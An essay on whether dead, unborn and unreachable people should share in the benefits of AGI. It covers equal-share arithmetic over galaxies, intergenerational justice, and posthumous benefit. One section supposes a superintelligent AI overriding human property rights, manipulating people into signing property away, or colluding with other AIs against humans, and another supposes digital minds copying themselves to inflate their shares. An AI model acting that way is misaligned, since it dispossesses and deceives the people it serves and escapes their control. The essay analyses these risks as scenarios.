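# Whether people of other times, places or universes should share in the benefits of AGI

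## The question, and what a share could mean

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do nearly all the intellectual work that people can do. If people manage to build it and keep it under control, it could make the world enormously richer. The existing debate about how to divide that wealth is almost entirely about people who will be alive to receive it. It leaves out the dead, people not yet born, and any beings who live too far away for anyone on Earth to meet. Whether they should also have a share is partly a question of justice and partly a question of what a share could mean for someone who is dead, unborn or out of reach.

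The computer engineer Wei Dai (2019) raised this question in one line of a long list, *Problems in AI Alignment that philosophers could potentially contribute to*. (AI alignment is the work of getting AI systems to pursue what people want them to pursue.) Under the heading "Fair distribution of benefits", Dai asked how the benefits of AGI should be distributed and gave two example rules: equal shares for all humans who currently exist, or shares according to how much AI service each person can afford to buy. Dai then asked about past and future people, and those who live elsewhere in this universe or in another one. This question is a problem for both rules, because equal shares for the living exclude the dead and the unborn by definition, and a market excludes them because they can't buy anything.

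One commenter under the list sorted Dai's questions by how much anyone could expect to learn from working on them. The commenter put fair distribution, as a philosophical question, among those that are in effect finished and have an answer nobody likes, which is that no argument for an ethical theory could ever be rigorous enough to show that the theory is correct. As policy analysis, the commenter thought, the question might still be worth working on. This dismissal of the philosophy seems too quick. Philosophers can find out that a certain kind of claim cannot apply to the dead, or that two popular principles give opposite answers about the unborn, without proving an ethical theory correct. And officials who write a policy that never mentions future people have still set those people's share at zero.

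The list did not lead to a body of research. In 2025 Dai reported that a few philosophers had called it helpful or said they would think about some of the problems, but Dai knew of no concrete follow-ups. Philosophers have written a great deal about justice between generations and about whether anything can harm the dead, but hardly anyone has applied that work to AGI.

### Benefit, claim and count

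People who say that someone "deserves a share" usually mean three things. It must be possible to benefit that person. The person must have a claim to the benefit, so that withholding it would wrong them rather than just be regrettable. And whoever divides the benefits must have some way to count the claimants in order to determine the size of a share.

Whether people have a claim to a share, whether they can benefit from it and whether we can count them are separate questions. A farm labourer who died under the Roman Empire may have as good a claim as anybody because of her work, and demographers can roughly count people like her, but it is hard to see what could benefit her now. A child born in the year 3000 can benefit from what earlier people leave behind, but nobody today knows how many such children there will be, and the number depends partly on what the living do with their resources.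 Someone in a galaxy beyond the reach of any signal may be alive and in need, but nothing that leaves Earth will ever reach them. If there are infinitely many such beings, their number is also a problem, because dividing a finite stock equally among them would give each one nothing. So even a good argument that the dead can suffer harm does not show that anyone owes them a share.

A good thing to do is also different from a debt. If Anna gives a stranger half of her lottery winnings, she does something good, but the stranger could not have complained had she kept the money. If she had borrowed the price of the ticket and promised the lender half the prize, the lender could complain if she kept it all. The difference becomes very large with future people. One can think it would be good if trillions of happy people came to exist, yet deny that any of them would have a complaint if they never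 did, since there would be nobody to complain. On many views, reasons to do good also add up across people, so that a huge population far outweighs a small one. Debts don't normally work like that, so Anna still owes her lender the money even if it would do more good elsewhere.

### Forms of a share, and grounds for one

A share could be resources that the owner can use as she likes, such as stock in an AI company or title to a star. It could be well-being, such as a long and healthy life, no matter who owns the machines that provide it. Or it could be the fulfilment of someone's wishes and values, as when a town preserves a forest because the woman who planted it wanted that.

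Which of these forms a share takes largely determines who can receive it. Control requires an owner who can make decisions, or a trustee who makes them on the owner's behalf. Well-being requires a living recipient, so the dead could have it only if a later civilisation somehow reconstructed them. A wish can be fulfilled without the person who held it being present or even knowing. That makes wish-fulfilment the natural form to consider for people who are dead or unreachable, though whether it benefits them is disputed.

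Giving beneficiaries control raises another problem. Directly after the line about other times and universes, Dai lists the question of whether the outcome will be good if beneficiaries use their share according to their own philosophical views. Dai calls the alternative "metaphilosophical paternalism". Someone who fears that people would waste a galaxy on a confused idea might prefer to give them well-being and keep the galaxy in trust. But then the trustees have to decide what well-being is, and they may be just as confused.

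Four grounds for a claim to a share come up often. The first is need. A starving man has a claim on spare food whatever he has done. The second is contribution, which gives an obvious case to the people whose books and code were used to train AI, and to their teachers. The third is equal standing towards things that nobody owns. If castaways land together on an empty island, none of them starts with a better claim to the coconuts than the others, and the same reasoning applies to the Andromeda galaxy, which nobody made either. The fourth is agreement, as when an investor buys stock on stated terms or a company promises to give away its profits above some ceiling.

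These grounds favour different people. The dead contributed a great deal but no longer need anything. People not yet born have contributed nothing so far, but they will have needs, and it is hard to say why being born earlier should give anyone a stronger claim to the Andromeda galaxy. Of the four grounds, agreement seems to cover the fewest people, because it ordinarily requires parties who can deal with each other.

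### What there is to divide

On the smallest scale, a share could mean a share of income on Earth, which is what the practical proposals would divide. In *Controlling the capital after AGI*, Trammell and Ho (2026) order these proposals by how much control they would give people over capital, meaning the firms and machines that produce the income once human labour earns little.

- Philanthropy gives people no control at all. The owners of the robots simply choose to make transfers.
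- Under a universal basic income the state pays everyone cash, and citizens' only hold on the capital is their vote.
- With a sovereign wealth fund the state itself owns shares. It collects dividends wherever the firms move and can govern them as a shareholder.
- Universal basic capital puts the assets in citizens' own hands.
- At the far end, citizens would also get a "kill switch" with which to shut down some of the machinery, much as workers on strike withdraw their labour.

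Control matters because cash payments may not last. Democracy and the welfare state may have spread after the Industrial Revolution partly because elites needed workers, and the state could stop paying once nobody needs them. Trammell and Ho point out, however, that nearly every developed country maintains large transfers to groups whose labour has little market value, above all the elderly.

All of these schemes pay only people who exist when the payments go out. A sovereign wealth fund comes nearest to an exception, since it could outlive its first beneficiaries and pay their grandchildren. The worry about basic income applies more strongly to everyone else in Dai's question. Unlike a pensioner without a job, the unborn can't vote. They can't use a kill switch either, so whatever they get will depend on the goodwill of people who would be richer without them, or on institutions that those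 people cannot easily undo.

The most that could be divided is everything a civilisation starting from Earth could ever reach, and some plans already divide other galaxies among people alive today. Ord (2021), in *The Edges of Our Universe*, calls this region the affectable universe. Because space is expanding at an accelerating rate, light that leaves Earth today will never reach anything that is now more than 16.5 billion light years away. From an estimated density of 0.0009 galaxies per cubic million light years, Ord calculates that a sphere of that radius contains 17.5 billion galaxies, which he rounds up to 20 billion to reflect the uncertainty. He puts the number of stars between 10²¹ and 10²³. *A Map of the Universe* had earlier estimated that radio signals from Earth will only ever pass about 2 × 10²¹ stars, which is within that range.

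So the usual figure of 20 billion galaxies is sound as an upper limit, and it assumes travel at close to the speed of light. At a tenth of that speed, the reachable radius is a tenth as large and the volume a thousandth, which leaves about 20 million galaxies. About 98 percent of the matter in the region is dark matter or very thin gas between the galaxies, and it may be of no use. The figure also depends on the standard account of dark energy, the unknown cause of the universe's accelerating expansion. If that account is wrong, there may be no finite limit.

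Ord also finds that nothing that travels more than halfway to the edge of the reachable universe can return or send a signal back, and that only about 2 billion galaxies lie within that halfway distance. Roughly nine tenths of the reachable galaxies can therefore never deliver anything to an owner who stays at home. One of these galaxies could matter to her only because things she wants to happen happen there, so her share would consist of fulfilled wishes, even if she legally owned the galaxy. Ord's other relevant result is that expansion carries about three galaxies a year out of reach, or one part in 5 billion. A century of argument about fairness would lose about one part in 50 million of the total, so expansion gives little reason to hurry.

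### Equal shares, worked out

If someone divided the 20 billion galaxies, with 2 × 10²¹ stars in them, equally per head, the size of each share would depend on who was counted.

| Who counts | People | Galaxies each | Stars each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone now alive | 8 billion | 2.5 | 250 billion |
| Every human ever born, including the living | 117 billion | 0.17 | 17 billion |
| Future people, if humanity lasts as long as a typical mammal species | 80 trillion | 1/4,000 | 25 million |

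The figure of 117 billion is a rough estimate of births up to 2022, from *How Many People Have Ever Lived on Earth?* by the Population Reference Bureau (PRB), a demographic research organisation. There are no population data for more than 99 percent of human existence, so PRB's demographers assumed population sizes and birth rates for each period and added up the births. They estimate that 55 billion of these people were born before the year 1, when life expectancy at birth was probably around ten years. An equal division among everyone ever born would therefore go in large part to people who died as small children, which is a reason for caution about basing the claims of the dead on what they contributed.

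The figure for future people is more an assumption than an estimate. If humanity lasts about a million years, as a typical mammal species does, and the population stays at today's level, there will be some 80 trillion more people. Our World in Data assumes the same species lifespan, but a population of 11 billion and lives of 88 years, which gives 100 trillion people, or 1/5,000 of a galaxy each. Neither number allows for settling space, which fits poorly with dividing up galaxies, and a civilisation that did settle space could have vastly more people. The number of future people is also partly a decision. *Public policy and superintelligent AI* (Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn, 2020) lists population alongside allocation among the things that long-term AI policy should give extra weight to. Under an equal division the two are hard to separate, because whoever controls the number of claimants also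 determines how much each one gets.

How much a new group reduces each share also depends on who is already included. Adding the 109 billion dead cuts each share by more than nine tenths if only the living were included before, but by less than 0.2 percent if 80 trillion future people were included too. Anyone who already gives future people equal shares therefore has little reason to exclude the dead on the grounds that including them would make shares smaller.

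How much a person loses by taking a smaller share depends on what the resources are for. Most things people want for themselves have diminishing returns. A second house, for example, adds less to a life than the first one did. Economists often model this with a logarithm, so that each doubling of a person's resources adds the same amount of well-being. Sharing among 80 trillion people instead of 8 billion divides each share by 10,000, which is about 13 halvings. By Ord's figures, humanity now controls about 12 trillion watts of power, or 1,500 watts per person, while the stars of the affectable universe give off about 4 × 10⁴⁶ watts. An equal share of that for each living person would amount to about 111 doublings of what people have now. Split among 80 trillion people, it would still come to about 98. On the logarithmic model, a living person who agreed to the wider division would keep 88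 percent of the improvement in well-being. If well-being levels off sooner than the logarithmic model implies, which seems likely to happen long before anyone owns a million stars, that person would keep nearly all of it.

Some aims don't have diminishing returns. A person who wants there to be as many happy lives as possible can use twice the galaxies to create twice the lives. If her share were cut by a factor of 10,000, she could create 99.99 percent fewer. How bad that is for her aim depends on what the other owners do with the resources, and if they happen to want the same thing, she loses nothing. So a quarrel over shares would mostly be between people with large and conflicting plans for the universe. It would hardly affect the comfort of people alive today, since one percent of the galaxies would be enough to give each of them a fortieth of a galaxy.

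### Whether there will be shares at all

All of this assumes that humans can direct AGI and that claims survive its arrival. *Dos Capital*, an essay on wealth and inequality after AGI, lists the unstated premises behind the forecast that people who invest wisely today will end up owning galaxies. Humans must remain the main holders of capital and keep making sensible investment decisions in a world of minds far better than theirs, and everyone must respect private property indefinitely, at any scale.

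The last of these premises is especially doubtful. Property rights are entries in government databases, and they hold because a state can enforce them. An AI more powerful than any state would not need to honour them, just as the Spanish did not need to buy the Aztecs' gold. Even an AI that kept to the letter of every contract could persuade people to sign their property away. A group of AIs might uphold property rights among themselves but not for humans. And an AI that cared about everyone would have little reason to preserve whatever distribution of wealth happened to exist when it arrived.

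The best reply is that developers train their systems to follow written rules and obey the law, and are not aiming for an AI that redesigns society. If that training carried over to much stronger systems, the present economy could grow into the later one with its property titles intact, partly because nobody would have had time to replace them. It is far from certain that the training would carry over, since current alignment methods are unreliable even on current systems.

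If AI ends up pursuing its own ends, nobody gets a share and the question no longer arises. If it serves people but does away with existing property titles, claims based on purchase or contract are at risk. People not yet born have no titles to lose, and claims based on need, or on people's equal standing towards things nobody made, are no weaker than before.

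## Future people: may the living take everything?

The case for including people not yet born takes three steps:

1. A later date of birth does not by itself weaken anyone's claim.
2. The resources are finite, and the first division of them may be permanent.
3. Therefore, if present people divide everything among themselves, they wrong the people who come later.

The argument has a gap before the third step, because present people could take everything and then leave it to their children. The conclusion follows only if later people have a claim that doesn't depend on their ancestors' generosity. Equal standing towards unowned things would give them such a claim, even if their great-grandparents had sold the family's share.

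### Does a later birth weaken a claim?

Economists routinely give future benefits less weight than present ones, for two reasons. Later people will probably be richer, so an extra dollar will do less for them, which is a reason to discount dollars. Some economists also discount well-being itself merely because it comes later, and only this would weaken people's claims because of when they live. In 1928 the philosopher and economist Frank Ramsey called discounting well-being in this way ethically indefensible. At a rate of just one percent a year, one death today would count as much as about 21,000 deaths a thousand years from now. Hardly anyone would discount a stranger's death by one percent for every mile of distance, and it is hard to see why years should be different.

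Uncertainty about whether future people will exist is a better reason to favor the living, but it doesn't reduce the claims of those who do come to exist. Humanity may die out, and then a share set aside for the people of the year 3000 would go to nobody, which is a reason to plan for unclaimed shares.

The non-identity problem, which Derek Parfit set out in *Reasons and Persons* (1984), is harder to answer. Suppose the living must choose between dividing all the galaxies now and keeping half in reserve. People would take different jobs, meet different partners and conceive children at different moments under each policy, so after a few generations the two populations would consist of entirely different people. Maria, born in 2400 under the first policy, finds that every star has an owner. She can't say that the reserve would have made her better off, because she would never have existed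 under that policy. If wronging people means making them worse off than they would otherwise have been, the living did not wrong her.

Parfit responded that an outcome can be worse even if it is worse for nobody in particular. That gives the living a reason to keep a reserve, but it doesn't give Maria a complaint. The philosopher Gregory Kavka gave an example that better supports one. A couple accept money to conceive a child whom they will hand over as a slave. The child owes his existence to the deal and may be glad to be alive, yet the deal plainly wrongs him. So people can violate someone's rights even if she would never have been born without the violation. Maria also has a simpler complaint. The owners are still keeping her out in 2400, after her birth, when letting her in can no longer prevent her from being born. The non-identity problem may excuse the people who first divided the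 galaxies, but it doesn't excuse those who still enforce the division against her.

Person-affecting views deny future people's claims more directly. The philosopher Jan Narveson's slogan was that morality is about "making people happy, not making happy people". If people have duties only to those who exist, the living owe the unborn nothing. In *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, Shulman and Bostrom (2020) point out that a strict version of this view implies that nobody has a moral reason to limit climate change for the sake of future generations, which most people cannot accept.

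A milder version, which seems to deserve more attention, is that nobody has a claim to be created, but anyone who is created has the same claims as everyone else. Wills already work this way when they leave money to grandchildren "born or yet to be born". On this view, the living could keep everything without wronging anyone if they stopped ageing and had no children. If they do have children, or build minds that matter morally, they have to leave them a share.

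### Would the first division last, and would later people need a share?

Whether an early division is permanent depends on who enforces it. *It's Still Easier To Imagine The End Of The World*, an essay on wealth after AGI, suggests that an AI that cared about everyone might well undo it, perhaps after letting the rich enjoy their status for a generation or two. If buyers got galaxies for almost nothing, a government a thousand years later could also declare the sale unfair and cancel it.

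A division could be made to last, however. AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, a scenario published in July 2026 as a recommendation for handling superintelligence, has a supplement on governing space. It suggests that every probe sent to another star might carry a superintelligent guard to stop the colonists from seizing stars that belong to others. Forethought's *A nightwatchman on every probe* (2026) works this out in more detail. News of a conquest could take millions of years to reach neighbouring galaxies, so punishing it afterwards would be useless. Each system therefore needs a guard from the start, and the guard must be stronger than everyone else there. Forethought calls this a lock-in event and wants the rules settled only after careful reflection. With such guards in place, Maria's descendants could not undo the division by force, or even by settling an empty star.

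The other doubt about the second premise is that later people may be so rich that they don't need anything from the living. John Rawls's principle of just savings shows why this matters. In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), Rawls imagines people who choose principles without knowing which generation they belong to. They would pick a rate of saving they would want earlier generations to have followed. Poor generations would save little and richer ones more. Once a society had secured just institutions, it could stop saving and would only need to pass on what keeps those institutions going. Rawls did not think justice requires each generation to make the next one richer.

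If AGI causes rapid growth, this principle requires very little of the living. In the scenario Scott Alexander describes in *Introducing Plan A* (2026), a yearly payment to each citizen rises from $25,000 in 2033 to $1.6 million in 2035. Asking people in 2033 to save for the people of 2035 would transfer money from poorer people to richer ones.

But income can grow like this only while there are unused resources to build with. Once every reachable star has an owner, a newcomer can be rich only if some owner pays her, trades with her or gives her something, and by then her labour may be worth nothing. So growth is a good reason to let the living consume freely out of income, but a much weaker reason to let them take permanent ownership of things that nobody can replace.

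### An equal share of nature

The philosopher Joseph Mazor has worked out what equal claims across generations would involve. He proposes dividing property rights in the natural world equally among all people, present and future. In the simplest case there are two people, Al and Bea, and Bea is born after Al dies. They have one canyon, which Al can leave alone or mine for gold. Mining would destroy the view, though Al could enjoy it first.

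- If access to the view is worth 2,000 gold nuggets to each of them and the mining rights are worth 1,500, Al may not mine. Leaving the canyon alone gives each of them 2,000.
- If the view is worth only 500, Al may mine but must leave Bea 1,000 nuggets. Each then has 1,000 in total.
- If four people will live after Al, one in each generation, and the view is worth 500 to each, he may not mine after all, because four views are worth more than the gold.

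The rule ignores how well off Al and Bea are, and Mazor thinks a strict version would be too harsh. Suppose Adam and Ben have 200 units of manna to divide. Ben is rich, and Adam will die unless he gets 120. Under strict equality, each gets 100 and Adam dies. Mazor therefore makes the equal division "non-absolute". Everyone starts with an equal share, but society may depart from it to serve other moral aims. The case for doing so is stronger the more serious those aims are, and weaker the more the right matters to the person who would lose it. Ben must give up 20 units but may well keep the rest. Mazor compares this to the way states treat an estate without a will. The heirs start with equal parts. The state then taxes them to help people in need, but often spares the family home.

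This rule applies rather well to AGI, but it covers only things that nobody made, because Mazor thinks people should keep the wealth they create by their own labour. So it would cover stars but not, at least directly, stock in an AI company.

Mazor would let poor Americans in 1900 mine an unremarkable canyon and keep the gold, because they needed it badly and their much richer descendants would hardly miss it. Mazor also grants that a generation could be entitled to more if it built schools and factories for later people, or if later people were going to discover new natural resources. Most of these reasons wouldn't justify a larger share for people who divide up the galaxies. They could relieve all the poverty on Earth with a tiny part of the galaxies' resources, and nobody could discover much later, because they would already have divided everything anyone can ever reach.

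### The case for dividing among the living

People who work on AI alignment have debated four rules for dividing resources after AGI. The first follows current control, so the owners of the AIs get what the AIs produce. The second gives equal shares to everyone now alive. The third has an aligned AI put resources wherever they do the most good, with no preference for existing people. The fourth rewards people in proportion to the good they did before AGI arrived.

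The first rule gives people a reason to grab control of AI systems instead of making them safe. The fourth is meant to fix such incentives, but it could encourage gambling. A developer might have to choose between trying to save the world herself, with a 10 percent chance of success, and standing aside for someone with a 15 percent chance. If she wants the reward, she will try it herself, because she gets nothing for standing aside and, if she fails, nobody will be left to punish her. Neither rule reserves anything for people who come later.

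The second rule is the one most people would probably call fair. Its critics call it a tyranny of the present, because it makes present people oligarchs over everyone born after them and fixes present values in place.

One defender of the rule accepts that the living may take everything, and sees no reason why present people shouldn't use the resources for what they want. On this view, anyone who cares about the total happiness of future generations can use her own share to promote it, but if she demands that everyone else contribute too, she gives them a reason to stop cooperating with her. A critic replies that people behind a veil of ignorance, who didn't know whether they would live early or late, would never agree to give everything to the early people.

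The defender replied that people in the far future may be so heavily modified that "I might have been one of them" makes no sense, in which case there is no bargain to strike with them from behind the veil of ignorance. The defender also argued that if a good argument for sharing with them exists, a superintelligent AI acting for its owner will find it and act on it, so nobody needs to promise anything now.

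Rawls's veil of ignorance is a way to find rules that don't favour those who happen to be in charge. It doesn't require kings to believe that they could have been born as peasants, though it won't persuade someone who sees no reason to use it. The second answer works only if the owners' AIs care about fairness when the owners don't, and only if the resources are still there by then. Those who demand that altruists give from their own share assume that all the resources already belong to the living, which is what the two sides disagree about.

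### When claimants can multiply

Including future people on equal terms also has a serious problem. Mazor's rule requires an estimate of how many people there will be. Mazor replies that executors make educated guesses when an estate may go to unborn grandchildren, but a guess doesn't help if the heirs can choose how many of them there will be.

Suppose ten people have equal claims to a stock, and one of them is a digital mind that can copy itself. If it makes 90 copies, there are 100 claimants. The original and its copies together hold 91 percent of the stock, and each of the other nine people drops from 10 percent to 1 percent. The others can protect themselves only by copying too. If they each make 90 copies, each original and its copies together hold 10 percent again, minus the resources spent on copying, but there are now 910 claimants.

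An obvious fix is to make the original and its copies split one share. Shulman and Bostrom suggest that someone who duplicates herself might have to share her voting power with her duplicates. In the example, the nine others would keep 10 percent each, and the original and its copies would get about 0.11 percent each. This removes the incentive to make copies, but it is hard on the copies, who didn't ask to exist and would each have about a ninetieth of what each of the nine others has.

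The rule also needs a definition of a copy. Otherwise, a mind could change a few memories in each duplicate and call them all children. Fixed shares per lineage would close that loophole, because copies and children would both count as descendants and have to live on what their founder received. But this is very close to dividing everything among the living and letting them bequeath it, except that the founders may not spend or sell the inheritance. Fixed shares per lineage also leave out minds that a company builds from scratch, which have no founder to inherit from.

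Charging the creator looks more promising. If humans could produce a baby every few minutes by putting garden waste into a machine, Shulman and Bostrom argue, societies would surely limit reproduction. They might set quotas, or require parents to post a bond large enough to meet the child's needs. The bond gives the newcomer a decent minimum, and because the person who chose to create her pays it, nobody else's share shrinks. One drawback is that newcomers have a claim only to enough, not to as much as the first generation got. Another is that the people who set the minimum will also be the ones who pay it.

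### Minds that get more out of everything

Digital minds raise a second difficulty even if their number stays fixed. Shulman and Bostrom use the term "super-beneficiary" for a being that is superhumanly efficient at turning resources into well-being. They describe nine ways a digital mind could become one. It might need far less energy than a human body, or think thousands of times faster, fitting thousands of years of experience into a single year. Its designers could also leave out the boredom that reduces human pleasures.

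This problem is most serious for claims based on need or on total well-being. If a basic income went equally to every mind, a fast-growing digital population could push the payment below what a human needs to survive. If the state counted everyone's benefit equally when deciding whom to pay, nearly all the money would go to the minds that are cheapest to run, since the sum that buys a human one more day might buy a digital mind a year. Mazor's rule is much less exposed because it never compares how much two people gain from a resource. A super-beneficiary would get one share like anyone else, unless society decided to depart from equal shares for its sake.

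Shulman and Bostrom propose a compromise in which super-beneficiaries get 99.99 percent of resources and humans get 0.01 percent. Someone who wants to maximise total well-being would get 99.99 percent of what she wants. Humans might still get over 90 percent of what they could have had, because the stock of resources is so large. This roughly fits the logarithmic model of well-being.

The difficulty is making the deal last once humans are a tiny, slow-thinking minority. Shulman and Bostrom suggest creating a majority of digital minds that want to uphold it, but they admit this raises the question of whether it is acceptable to engineer someone's consent. Engineering a human child's consent would certainly be troubling.

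### Keeping something back

If later people have claims but nobody knows how many there will be, the natural response is to hold part of the stock in reserve. Norway does this with its oil money. The state puts the revenue in a fund that invests abroad. Under a rule from 2001, governments should, over time, spend only the fund's expected real return, which they now put at 3 percent a year. The capital stays intact, so Norwegians born after the oil runs out will still benefit.

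A fund like this would suit the income from AI companies, but it is a weaker model for everything else. The payment per person falls as the population grows, so a digital population that doubled every year would halve it every year. A fund can also pay out forever only if its assets earn a return, but a star's fuel is fixed and earns none. Norway's rule is also a political commitment that living voters can change.

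The supplement to *AI 2040* considers a different kind of reserve for space, which would release 10 percent of the resources now, 10 percent in a century, 10 percent in a millennium and so on. Waiting would lose almost nothing at first, because cosmic expansion puts galaxies out of reach so slowly. But if each wait were ten times as long as the last, the tenth release would come after 10 billion years, when most unsettled galaxies would be out of reach, so caretaker probes would have to claim them much earlier.

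Staged release gives later people a chance at a share, but it leaves open who should get each portion. If a portion is divided equally among whoever is alive in a hundred years, people have a century to increase their share by making copies of themselves. One critic would allocate only the stars within 1,000 light years at first and leave each further shell to some later contest or civic process. That sphere holds a tiny fraction of the stars within reach, so this plan would leave nearly everything for later. It would also let people correct mistakes between rounds.

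The same critic objects more strongly to the scenario letting people sell their claims to space. After the Soviet Union fell, Russians received vouchers for state companies. Many sold them cheaply, and within a decade a few people controlled much of the economy. If people can use resources to live longer, someone with a thousand galaxies might live a thousand times as long as someone with one, and the difference would be permanent. The critic would ban all such sales, as many countries ban the sale of organs.

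A commenter on the announcement of *AI 2040* doubted that many people would sell their share of the galaxies, arguing that there isn't enough money on Earth to tempt them. The arithmetic gives this some support. If buyers spent all the world's wealth on galaxies, the average price would be about $25,000 per galaxy, or roughly $60,000 for one person's equal share. That would tempt a poor farmer today, but probably not someone who receives over a million dollars a year, as everyone does in the scenario.

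A ban on sales would help only those future people whose ancestors held a share and passed it on. A tax would reach the others too. Forethought tentatively suggests that the guards on the probes could collect taxes for public goods. The same system could collect a small levy on every holding and pay it to newcomers as they arrive, so nobody would have to predict how many there would be. If whoever created the newcomers also had to pay a bond, it would be hard to exploit the system by copying people. But the owners would have to accept the levy before the first probes left, because afterwards the guards would enforce whatever rules they had been given.

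## Past people: can the dead be owed or given anything?

The dead did much of the work that led to AGI, but unlike people born after its benefits are divided, they won't be there to receive a share. The complaint that this is unfair is old. In 1784 Kant, in *Idea for a Universal History from a Cosmopolitan Point of View*, found it strange that generation after generation should work on a building in which only the last will live. The nineteenth-century Russian writer Alexander Herzen called human development a kind of chronological unfairness, because latecomers benefit from the work and sacrifices of others.

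In *A Theory of Justice*, Rawls calls such feelings natural but misplaced. Economic benefits flow only forward in time, and because nobody can change that, it is neither just nor unjust. Later people can save for their successors, but they can do nothing for the worst-off members of an earlier generation.

Rawls's answer depends on what people can do. Suppose doctors could revive a weaver who died in 1850. Rawls would still be right about her first life, since nobody could shorten her days at the mill. But the doctors could give her a second life, and whether they owed her one would be a question of justice. Rawls also speaks only of economic benefits, which leaves open whether carrying out a dead woman's wishes does anything for her.

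### Did the dead earn a share?

The best argument that the living owe the dead something starts from contribution:

1. People who help to make a joint product have a claim on part of the proceeds.
2. Past people made the knowledge, institutions and texts from which developers build AGI.
3. Death does not cancel a claim.
4. There is some way to honour the claims of the dead.

The second premise is the easiest to defend. Alperovitz and Daly collect the evidence in *Unjust Deserts* (2008), the book from which *The Rich Are Hogging Our Common Inheritance* is excerpted. Output per person has grown more than twentyfold since 1800, although people work no harder now. The economist Robert Solow attributed nearly 90 percent of productivity growth between 1909 and 1949 to technical change, and William Baumol credited innovation since 1870 with nearly 90 percent of current output.

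These figures, however, measure the value of knowledge, not how much credit each dead person deserves. Newton and Leibniz each worked out calculus, so the world would have had it even if one of them had never lived. Because so many of the dead died as small children, shares in proportion to contribution would go mostly to a small minority, and nobody could calculate them.

The first premise has more serious problems. Many contributors have already been paid, and a bricklayer who got a fair wage has no further claim when the house triples in value. Others gave their work away. Watson (2009), reviewing *Unjust Deserts*, points out that a book written today may make some later scholar rich, but that its author gets far more satisfaction from writing it than money is ever likely to provide. Still others contributed unintentionally, as Kant remarks of earlier generations, and a woman who plants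 roses for herself is owed nothing by the people who enjoy walking past them.

None of these replies defeats the claim of an enslaved cotton picker, who received no wage and made no gift. But her complaint is that people stole her labour and her freedom, and it would be just as strong if the cotton had burned in the warehouse. So the strongest claims of the dead seem to be for compensation for wrongs done to them, and these claims don't depend on whether their work helped to produce AGI.

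Another question is who should receive what is owed to the dead. Alperovitz and Daly describe inherited knowledge as an unearned gift from the past and conclude that all members of society should benefit from it. US Senator Bernie Sanders reasons similarly about AI in *The Public Should Own Half of the Big A.I. Companies* (2026), arguing that companies built it on books, code, art and ideas "spanning generations". A bill by Sanders, which Gizmodo reports would pay Americans $1,000 a year, uses the same words.

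Watson objects that if past society produced today's profits, the claim to them belongs to past society rather than to people living now. Sternberg (2010), in *The Knowledge Inheritance Theory of Distributive Justice*, likewise accuses Alperovitz and Daly of applying the idea of justice where it doesn't belong. Watson's objection seems right about debts. If Tom owes money to a dead woman who had no heirs, her neighbours can't each demand a share. The state may take the money, as it takes other estates without heirs, but only because nobody has a better claim.

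That suggests a better argument for sharing. If nobody alive earned the stock of knowledge, nobody alive has a better claim to it than anyone else, just as with the Andromeda galaxy. This argument doesn't require that we owe the dead anything, but it covers far more people than Sanders's bill does. Foreigners wrote many of the books, and Americans now alive did no more to earn Newton's discoveries than people not yet born.

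### Can anything benefit the dead?

The third premise, that death does not cancel a claim, is hard to defend if nothing can be good or bad for a person once she is dead. Epicurus argued that death is nothing to us, because while we exist it hasn't come, and once it has come we no longer exist. If the dead cannot be harmed because they no longer exist, they cannot be benefited either.

The philosophers George Pitcher and Joel Feinberg argued in the 1980s that people can be harmed by events after their death. Feinberg held that some interests survive their owner, such as an interest in one's reputation or in the safety of one's children. Pitcher argued that the harm falls on the person as she was before she died, not on the corpse. On his view, the later event makes something true of her without causing anything in the past, much as the end of the world during the next presidency would make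 it true that the current president is the second-to-last.

The difficulty is saying when the harm takes place. Suppose a woman spends forty happy years building an orphanage and it burns down the day after her funeral. On Pitcher's account, she was badly off in one respect for all those years, though neither she nor anyone else could have known it. The philosopher James Stacey Taylor argues in *Death, Posthumous Harm, and Bioethics* (2012) that events after a person's death cannot affect that person, so posthumous harms and benefits are both impossible.

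The two sides disagree about whether a life can go better or worse because of things the person never experiences. Burkett (2026), in *Does AI-Resurrection Harm the Dead?*, gives the example of students who mock their teacher and make sure he never finds out. This isn't bad for him according to hedonism, on which only pleasure and pain matter, but it is according to desire theory, because he wants their respect. Desire theory can also explain how people could benefit after they die. Filmmakers recently used AI to put the actor Val Kilmer, who died in 2025, into a film he had been too ill to shoot. His family says he badly wanted to be in it, so on this theory the filmmakers may have done him some good.

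But desire theorists have to decide which desires count. Burkett, for example, once wanted to be a lawyer and is not worse off for having become a philosopher instead. Some authors therefore count a desire only if the person still has it when it is fulfilled. This rules out posthumous benefit, since the dead have no desires.

The dead could have a claim on us even if nothing we do can benefit them. An earlier version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intergenerational Justice* denies that the living have duties of justice to past people, but allows that they have moral duties because of rights those people had while alive. If Anna promises her dying father that she will look after his dog, she does wrong if she abandons it, whether or not this makes her father's life worse. But few of the dead received a promise from anyone now alive, and those who died before anyone imagined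 AGI could not have asked for a share of it.

### Wishes, heirs and unfinished work

The most direct way to give the dead a share is to carry out their wishes. Nobody knows what most of the 109 billion dead wished for. Many wishes can no longer come true, because most people wanted their children to recover or the harvest not to fail. Some people wanted their enemies' descendants to suffer. The wishes that are known, harmless and still possible might cost very little to fulfil, so even someone who thinks Taylor is probably right could set aside a small amount for them.

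The economist Robin Hanson has an argument for giving the dead vastly more. *Ancestor Worship is Efficient*, a post on Hanson's blog Overcoming Bias, starts from cost-benefit analysis, in which economists count satisfied preferences as benefits and use interest rates to compare sums at different times. The dead had preferences too. In the historical records, nearly risk-free rates stayed above 9 percent a year from 3000 BC to 1350 AD, which compounds to a factor of more than 10¹⁶². So if someone in 3000 BC would have paid a dollar for something, the method would justify spending up to 10¹⁶² dollars on it now, though the observable universe contains only about 10⁸⁰ atoms.

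Hanson agrees that this would bankrupt everyone, and blames the law, because courts refuse to enforce many arrangements meant to last long after their makers die. If courts had allowed trusts to grow for centuries, the trusts would have dominated the economy and interest rates would have fallen. The ancestors' wishes would then count for far less in the calculation.

A simpler reply is that an interest rate is the price of a small loan, and nobody could have earned 9 percent on a large fund for four thousand years. Without the compounding, the argument rests only on the ancestors' poverty. If people today are a hundred times richer, a dollar was worth a hundred times as much to the ancestor on the logarithmic model of well-being. A factor of a hundred may be a reason to take her wishes seriously, but it is far smaller than 10¹⁶². The calculation also assumes that satisfying her preference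 benefits her, which Taylor denies.

Hanson would like courts to enforce more of these long-term deals, because they leave both sides better off. A commenter on the post gives an example of what happens without enforcement. The bishop who founded New College, Oxford, in 1379 provided for ten chaplains, three clerks and sixteen choristers to pray for his soul. The college now has one chaplain, and the bishop gets two prayers a year.

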